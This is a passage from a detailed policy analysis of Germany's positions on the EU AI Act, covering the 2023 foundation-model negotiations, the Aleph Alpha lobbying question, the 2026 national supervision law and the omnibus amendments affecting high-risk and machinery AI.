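Their plan for sanctions was the hardest part to defend. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules over an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU "could" set up a system of penalties after studying what had gone wrong. The advantage is that legislators could base the penalties on proven failures. But developers would know that their first few breaches would bring only bad publicity, and a new penalty system might take years to agree.

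Finally, the three governments rejected separate tiers. Parliament and the Spanish presidency worried most about the largest models, and a single set of rules is likely to be either too heavy for a start-up or too light for OpenAI. The German AI Association answered that the proposed criterion, the amount of computation used in training, was impractical and inflexible. This was a good objection, because developers keep building more capable models with the same computation. The criterion's main merit is that developers can estimate it before training begins, when they can't yet estimate the harm a model will do.

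### One developer under both systems

Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, sells access to it across the EU and publishes nothing about safety testing.

Under the non-paper, the company would have to publish a model card that addressed security in some way. But the non-paper mentions red-teaming results only as an example of good practice, so the company could omit them and argue that it had complied. If the code of conduct did require them, a competitor could report the omission to the AI body, which would publish the suspected breach. The company could then add a paragraph to its card or ignore the matter. It would pay no fine, and would risk one in future only if such breaches became common enough for the EU to create a penalty system.

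Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Unless the provider successfully rebuts that presumption, it must test the model, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

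The Act does not oblige the company to publish its safety tests. If the company ran them properly and documented them for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, not publishing them may be legal. The code of practice of July 2025 goes a little further, since companies that sign it promise to publish summaries of their safety reports where this helps to reduce systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show compliance with the law in another way.

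If a company ran no tests, the AI Office can demand documents, examine the model and order improvements, and the Commission can restrict the model or take it off the market. The Commission can also fine the company up to three percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million. If the same company had used a tenth of the computation, it would normally have to provide only the basic documentation. However, the Commission can also place a smaller model in the upper tier for other reasons, such as its number of users.

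### What the three governments got

Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. During the talks, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker said at a press briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) that the Act was in a better position than anyone had expected two days earlier, because a compromise on foundation models seemed to be in place.

| Demand in the non-paper | Result in the Act |
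|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not models | Lost: models have their own chapter of legal duties |
| Codes of conduct | Partly won: codes of practice spell out the duties until harmonised standards exist |
| Model cards | Largely won: documentation is the main duty for ordinary models |
| No sanctions at first | Mostly lost: the Act provides for fines, but they became possible only in August 2026, a year after the duties began |
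| No separate tier for the largest models | Lost |

The ministry described this as a success. Franziska Brantner, a Green politician and Habeck's parliamentary state secretary, told the digital committee on 13 December that the result for foundation models was very close to what Germany had proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). She said Germany had never wanted to keep them out of the law, but had wanted codes of practice for smaller ones. Her reading was generous, because the proposal paper had rejected tiers outright. Her claim was better supported on the codes and on two older German aims, the exemption for research and the rules on test beds. Germany had also wanted the upper tier to depend on more than one fixed number and largely achieved this, though it later asked for changes to the threshold.

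Brantner added that the government was critical of the planned exemption for open-source models, although the ministry was funding an open language model at the time. Thomas Jarzombek, a Christian Democrat, called the whole deal the worst of both worlds because it permitted biometric surveillance and imposed too much bureaucracy on foundation models.

### The Aleph Alpha charge

Critics suspected that Berlin had taken up the cause of one company, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, much as Paris had with Mistral. BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), an internal memo from April of that year, proposed inviting Aleph Alpha, two other start-ups and ten large listed companies to a 45-minute video call on large AI models. The ministry wanted to alert executives to the technology and hear about their plans. The memo came from the AI unit, whose head also accompanied Brantner to the committee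 hearing on the Act, but it does not mention the Act. In its lobbying register entry, Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), Aleph Alpha listed AI regulation among its subjects and declared between €30,001 and €40,000 of spending for 2023 and about a third of one full-time post. These sums are small, but lobbying spending is a poor measure of a founder's access to a minister.

When Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million in November 2023, Habeck said that Europe would gain little from having the best regulation but no European companies, according to TNW's *How Europe is racing to resolve its AI sovereignty woes*. Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder, said that the outcome of the negotiations could decide whether it survived. After the deal, Aleph Alpha called the requirements demanding and warned of extra work, but welcomed the rules' ability to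 adapt to new technology.

The ministry wanted Aleph Alpha to succeed, was in contact with it and took a position the company liked. The company may have caused the ministry to take that position, but this is an inference, and there are other explanations. The industry federations wanted much the same thing, the FDP was already sceptical of regulation, and Italy signed without having a comparable company to protect. Opposing the two tiers was also an odd way to help Aleph Alpha, because its models were trained with far less computation than the threshold eventually chosen. Parliament's duties for all models would have affected it more. Most likely, Habeck saw the company as proof that Europe could still compete, and this made him receptive to arguments he was hearing from most of German industry.

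Aleph Alpha did not become a European rival to OpenAI. It earned less than €1 million in 2023 and later moved from building leading models to software that helps organisations use AI, according to the Chinese finance site CFi.CN (2026). In July 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral (MLex, *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models*, 2025). On 16 September 2026 it agreed to merge with the Canadian company Cohere in a deal with a reported value of $20 billion (Deutscher, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, 2026). The new company is to use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Regulators still had to approve the merger at that point (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). The Act is unlikely to have caused the change of course, because the duties for general-purpose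 models began only in August 2025 and the company was earning very little long before that.

### Wissing gives way

The December deal still needed the member states' approval, and in January 2024 the German government could not say whether it would approve the deal. The two lead ministries supported it. Wissing's digital ministry did not lead on the Act, but the German position needed its agreement, and Wissing refused to give it. His refusal put him at odds with the Greens and Social Democrats. It was also awkward for his party, the FDP, because its justice minister, Marco Buschmann, had helped negotiate the text.

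France was also unhappy and wanted to reopen the rules on general-purpose models. Germany and France together have about 34 percent of the EU's population, so with two more states they could have stopped the Act. Even the AI companies' association, KI Bundesverband (2024), said on 26 January that it was surprised by the government's hesitation. It disliked parts of the text, especially the definition of AI, but feared that the Act's failure would do more damage, because the European elections in June would bring months of uncertainty. By 29 January the Chancellery had stepped in, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024).

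Wissing dropped his opposition the next day, and the economics and justice ministries announced that Germany would vote yes (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2024). He said that he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized firms (Mangin, *Artificial intelligence*, Agence Europe). He also promised to use all the leeway available in applying the Act to avoid double regulation (Bloomberg, *Germany to back EU AI Act as digital ministry drops opposition*, 2024). After weeks of resistance, he had gained little on the rules for models, which stayed in the law with their two tiers.

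Without Germany, France had no realistic way to block the Act. Bertuzzi (2024) described the German decision as the moment the balance tipped against Paris. On 2 February the ambassadors in Coreper approved the text unanimously. Habeck called it a successful balancing act, and BMWK (2024) credited German lobbying in Brussels with keeping the duties for general-purpose models limited and simple. Parliament voted for the Act in March, and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May 2024. The same day, the AI companies' association KI Bundesverband called for quick answers on who would supervise the Act in Germany (*Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union*, 2024). Brantner had been unable to name an authority in December.

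## Applying the AI Act and pressing to change it, 2024 to 2026

Germany took until July 2026 to settle who would supervise the AI Act. The Act applies directly in every member state, but it relies on national authorities, and a national law has to name them. *The AI Act in Germany*, by Monsees and Fuß, lists what the government had to do. By 2 August 2025 it had to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and a notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that test some systems beforehand. It also had to make rules on penalties. The Act caps fines at €35 million or seven percent of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI, and at €15 million or three percent for most other breaches, but German authorities needed a national procedure before they could fine anyone. At least one regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under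 an authority's guidance, was due by 2 August 2026.

### The network agency or the data protection authorities

In May 2024 the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities asked for its members to supervise AI under the Act. They already examined AI systems that process personal data, and ministers cannot give them instructions. The Act points to data protection authorities for sensitive uses such as policing and border control. If another body supervised everything else, a company selling hiring software would have to deal with two authorities about the same product.

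The economics and justice ministries, which then shared the lead, preferred the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy, telecoms, post and railways. The Act is built like a product safety law, and much of the AI it covers, such as software that controls a power grid, has little to do with personal data. Data protection oversight in Germany is also split between a federal commissioner and state authorities, and companies have long complained that these bodies interpret the same rules differently. Monsees and Fuß add that an agency with experience of complex technical infrastructure could start work quickly.

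The weak point was the supervisor's independence. The Bundesnetzagentur belongs to the economics ministry's portfolio, so the ministry that paid companies to develop AI would also have been responsible for their main supervisor. The agency was meant to advise and encourage AI companies as well as supervise them. Independence matters little for AI in a machine or a power grid, but it matters more when the police use the system.

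The two ministries produced a draft law in December 2024, a month after Scholz's coalition collapsed. The draft lapsed with the old parliament, because a new Bundestag does not take over its predecessor's unfinished bills. BMDS, the new digital ministry, then took over the work and produced its own draft in September 2025, after the EU deadline. This draft kept the Bundesnetzagentur as the main supervisor. The cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026, as Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) reported the same day.

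### Who supervises what

The law, known as the KI-MIG, gives the Bundesnetzagentur every AI system that it does not assign to somebody else, and it assigns a good many:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A company's software for choosing job applicants | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A bank's software for judging borrowers | BaFin, the financial regulator |
| AI in a medical device or a lift | The authority that already supervises the product |
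| Face recognition used by the federal police | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Face recognition used by a state's police | An authority that the state names |

One bank can therefore have two AI supervisors, BaFin for its lending software and the Bundesnetzagentur for its hiring software. The government defended this in its reply to objections from the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. It argued that the two kinds of software carry quite different risks and that BaFin should not have to become an expert on recruitment (Bundesregierung, 2026). For products, it similarly argued that an inspector cannot judge the AI in a machine separately from the machine, so one authority should look at both.

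KoKIVO, a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, is supposed to coordinate this network. It lends its AI specialists to other authorities and helps them interpret the Act consistently. It can offer training and recommend how to test a system, but its recommendations are not binding.

The independent chamber (UKIM) supervises AI in law enforcement, border control, the courts and elections, along with certain biometric systems. Its members come from the Bundesnetzagentur. In March 2026 the Bundesrat doubted whether this arrangement satisfied EU law, which requires a data protection authority or an equally independent body to supervise these uses, and warned that Germany could face infringement proceedings. The government replied that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber would act with complete independence. The Left party objected that the same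 people would lead both the agency and the chamber. That objection is hard to dismiss, because a chamber that is formally free from instructions can still depend on the agency for its staff and budget.

### The states get what some had asked for

The chamber has no power over state authorities. Earlier plans were more centralised, but several states and data protection authorities objected that federal officials would be overseeing the states' own police and courts, which the constitution does not allow. The bill therefore left each state to supervise its own public bodies.

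The Bundesrat then criticised the result in its statement of 27 March. It feared that supervision would be split among many state authorities, each hiring scarce specialists and perhaps reaching a different verdict on the same police software. It asked for a way for the states to transfer the task to the federal level by treaty. It also rejected the bill's estimate that the states would face one-off costs of only €28,000. The states had helped to create the fragmentation they now criticised, although their position was not entirely inconsistent, since volunteering to give up a power is different from losing it.

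The government rejected the Bundesrat's proposal to put the Bundesnetzagentur in charge of all products, but promised to look at the treaty idea. The Bundestag's digital committee made smaller changes. Its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) describes a joint federal and state committee on AI and two compulsory evaluations of the new structure, one within 18 months and the other within three years. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for the bill. The Greens voted against it because they considered supervision too weak and under-resourced. The far-right AfD opposed it as bureaucratic, citing 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and €49 million a year in extra costs. The Left abstained.

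The full Bundestag passed the law on 11 June (Bundestag 2026). The Bundesrat cleared it in July, and it took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. Under the final arrangement, the states may delegate their supervisory powers to the Bundesnetzagentur (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). How the system works will depend largely on whether they do. Bitkom called the structure pragmatic but warned in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* of a patchwork if the 16 states don't coordinate. The association of the TÜV companies, which test products for safety, wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to quickly build up its procedures for approving testing bodies (Mittelstand Cafe, *KI-MIG*, 2026).

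### Room to experiment

The economics ministry has promoted regulatory test beds since Altmaier's time, for technologies from delivery robots to drones, and it kept responsibility for them after 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, however, is responsible for AI sandboxes. It must run at least one, mainly for small and medium-sized firms, and the states may set up their own. A company in a sandbox must still obey the AI Act, but it cannot be fined under the Act if it follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

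Companies can also apply to test a high-risk system under real conditions outside the sandbox. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company has permission, as KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) explains to the association's members. This protects start-ups from delays, but an overworked authority may let through a test it should have stopped. The Bundesrat was worried about the sandbox itself because the bill provided no technical infrastructure for it. A small firm might get advice there but no computing power to train or test its system.

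The government also plans a federal experimentation act to make it easier to suspend German rules temporarily for trials of new technology. The act could help with a permit for a self-driving delivery vehicle, for example. The AI Act would still apply, because national law cannot override an EU regulation.

### The missing standards

The AI Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an engineer cannot test. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into measurements and procedures. A company that follows them can presume it complies with the law. Without them, it has to work out its own method and hope the authority agrees, which is expensive for a firm with 80 employees and no legal department.

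From 2019 the ministry backed a roadmap for AI standards by DIN, Germany's standards institute, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical and information technology. About 300 experts worked on the first edition, which appeared in late 2020 and mapped out which standards AI would need. A second edition in December 2022 listed more than 100 specific needs and took the planned EU law into account. A national roadmap can only identify gaps, because the standards that count under the AI Act come from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose committees work by consensus. The Commission wanted those standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date by a wide margin.

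Their delay became the main reason for postponing the law. The amending law, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives a second reason, which is that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Germany was one of those states, and it still had no supervisor of its own while it was asking Brussels for more time.

### What Germany asked for in October 2025

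The government wanted four main changes to the Act. The first was a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk AI. The practical case was strong, because companies could hardly prepare for standards that did not exist. Critics answered that people rejected by hiring or credit systems would go without protection for longer, and the Left wanted the government to oppose any postponement. Many of the experts who write the standards also work for companies that will have to follow them, and those companies have less reason to hurry if late standards delay the rules.

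Germany got slightly more than it had asked for. The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than the 2024 Act had set. Press reports disagree about the original date for products, and one recital of the amending law mentions only August 2026 for all high-risk systems, but the 2024 Act gave 2 August 2027.

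The delay will last much longer for some systems. Once a company lawfully sells one unit before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old conditions as long as the design stays unchanged. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although software companies will find it hard to leave a product unchanged for that long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

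Germany's second request was to drop the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private users, such as banks that score borrowers, must consider whom it might harm and how those people could complain. The best argument for abolishing this assessment is that data protection law already requires a similar one. Critics reply that a data protection assessment starts from what happens to personal data and can miss other harms, such as a benefits system that handles single parents' data properly but treats them unfairly. The Act also lets users build on the data protection assessment they have already done, so abolishing the rights assessment would save them little. It would also weaken protection for people who rarely know that a system was used to judge them.

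Third, the government wanted wider relief for small firms. The objection is that a company's size affects how much paperwork it can handle but is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A company with 30 employees can sell software that sorts a million job applications. The amending law nevertheless extends several concessions. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. Lower caps on fines now also cover "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a medium-sized firm. This helps many of the larger Mittelstand manufacturers, which had been just too big to qualify for the earlier relief.

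Germany's last request concerned the largest general-purpose models. It wanted the test for "systemic risk" to consider more than the computing power used in training, an issue unresolved since its 2023 non-paper. Defenders of the computing threshold reply that the Act already allows exceptions for models above and below it. A test based on capabilities would be closer to the actual risk, but companies and regulators would first have to agree on how to measure capabilities. The Commission keeps its power to adjust the threshold without a new law.

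### Reiche, Wildberger and Merz

The three politicians who spoke for Germany on changing the Act pressed for somewhat different things. Wildberger, the digital minister, had the lead on the Act and focused on its timetable. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, Germany and France jointly called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. A day later the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the amending law.

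Reiche no longer had formal control over the AI Act file. She called for simpler or later rules on behalf of industry, and her ministry was particularly interested in AI in machines. Chancellor Merz wanted more than a delay and argued for exempting industrial AI from much of the Act. His demand was close to the interests of Reiche's ministry, but the German position was not hers alone, and Wildberger's ministry had to negotiate it. In September 2026 the government also rejected slowing AI development in Europe.

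### A machine maker before and after the omnibus

Negotiators agreed on the omnibus in May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would have started. Its most important change for German industry concerns machinery. For example, a company might build packaging machines with a camera that monitors the area around the blades and machine-learning software that stops the machine when it detects a hand. Because the software performs a safety function, it is high-risk AI if it is also the self-learning kind that an outside body must check under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

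| | AI Act of 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the AI duties | 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Where the duties stand | AI Act, alongside machinery law | Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend |
| What they require | Risk management, suitable training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy, incident reports | Requirements that reflect the same list |
| Which standards help | Those under the AI Act | The same ones, until machinery has its own |
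| Who checks in Germany | The machinery authority | The machinery authority, with KoKIVO's help |

The company will therefore still have to show that it trained the software on enough pictures of hands in gloves, in poor light and at odd angles, but the requirement will be in another law. If the camera only looked for crooked labels, the software would normally not be high-risk. The omnibus also clarifies that functions such as convenience or ordinary quality control do not make something a safety component, but a component whose failure endangers people still counts as one.

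Industry argued that machine makers faced double regulation. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires machines to be safe and covers some self-learning safety systems. Under two laws, a manufacturer has to follow two sets of terms and two bodies of guidance, and may have to justify the same emergency stop to an inspector twice. For a firm that sells a dozen machines a year, each adapted to one customer, the duplicated work can cost more than the AI itself.

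The European Trade Union Confederation saw no need for the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to notice a colleague and does not brake. Without logs and testing data, nobody can find out whether the sensor, the training data or the software was at fault. They point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, such as letting manufacturers deal with AI risks within their existing risk management for the machine. A recital in the omnibus even states that the Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, yet the omnibus moves machinery out because of possible overlaps.

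Ståhl and Romani also warn that machinery now faces uncertainty until 2028. This criticism of the exemption is partly unfair. The rules for AI in lifts and medical devices do not apply until August 2028 either, because the omnibus delayed them for all products, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the general safety requirements for machines still apply in full. The main danger is that the Commission misses its deadline, in which case a lift maker will have AI duties in August 2028 and the packaging firm will not. Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to object to the Commission's text, so it should be ready by spring 2028.

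The case for keeping one law for all industries is also broader. The same hand-detecting software might run in a packaging machine, a lift door and a hospital robot, and its supplier would prefer one set of rules for all of them. Other industries will now ask why machinery got special treatment. The omnibus gives them milder relief by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that the matching AI Act duties can be lifted.

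Machine builders complained that the compromise might be more complicated than the old arrangement. They have reason to worry, because the packaging firm must still consult the AI Act to learn whether its software is high-risk. It must then turn to the Machinery Regulation for duties the Commission has yet to set, and meanwhile rely on AI Act standards that are also late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk AI excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She is largely right about the duties for machinery, if the Commission copies them faithfully from the AI Act. But the transfer also gives manufacturers another chance to argue over every requirement.
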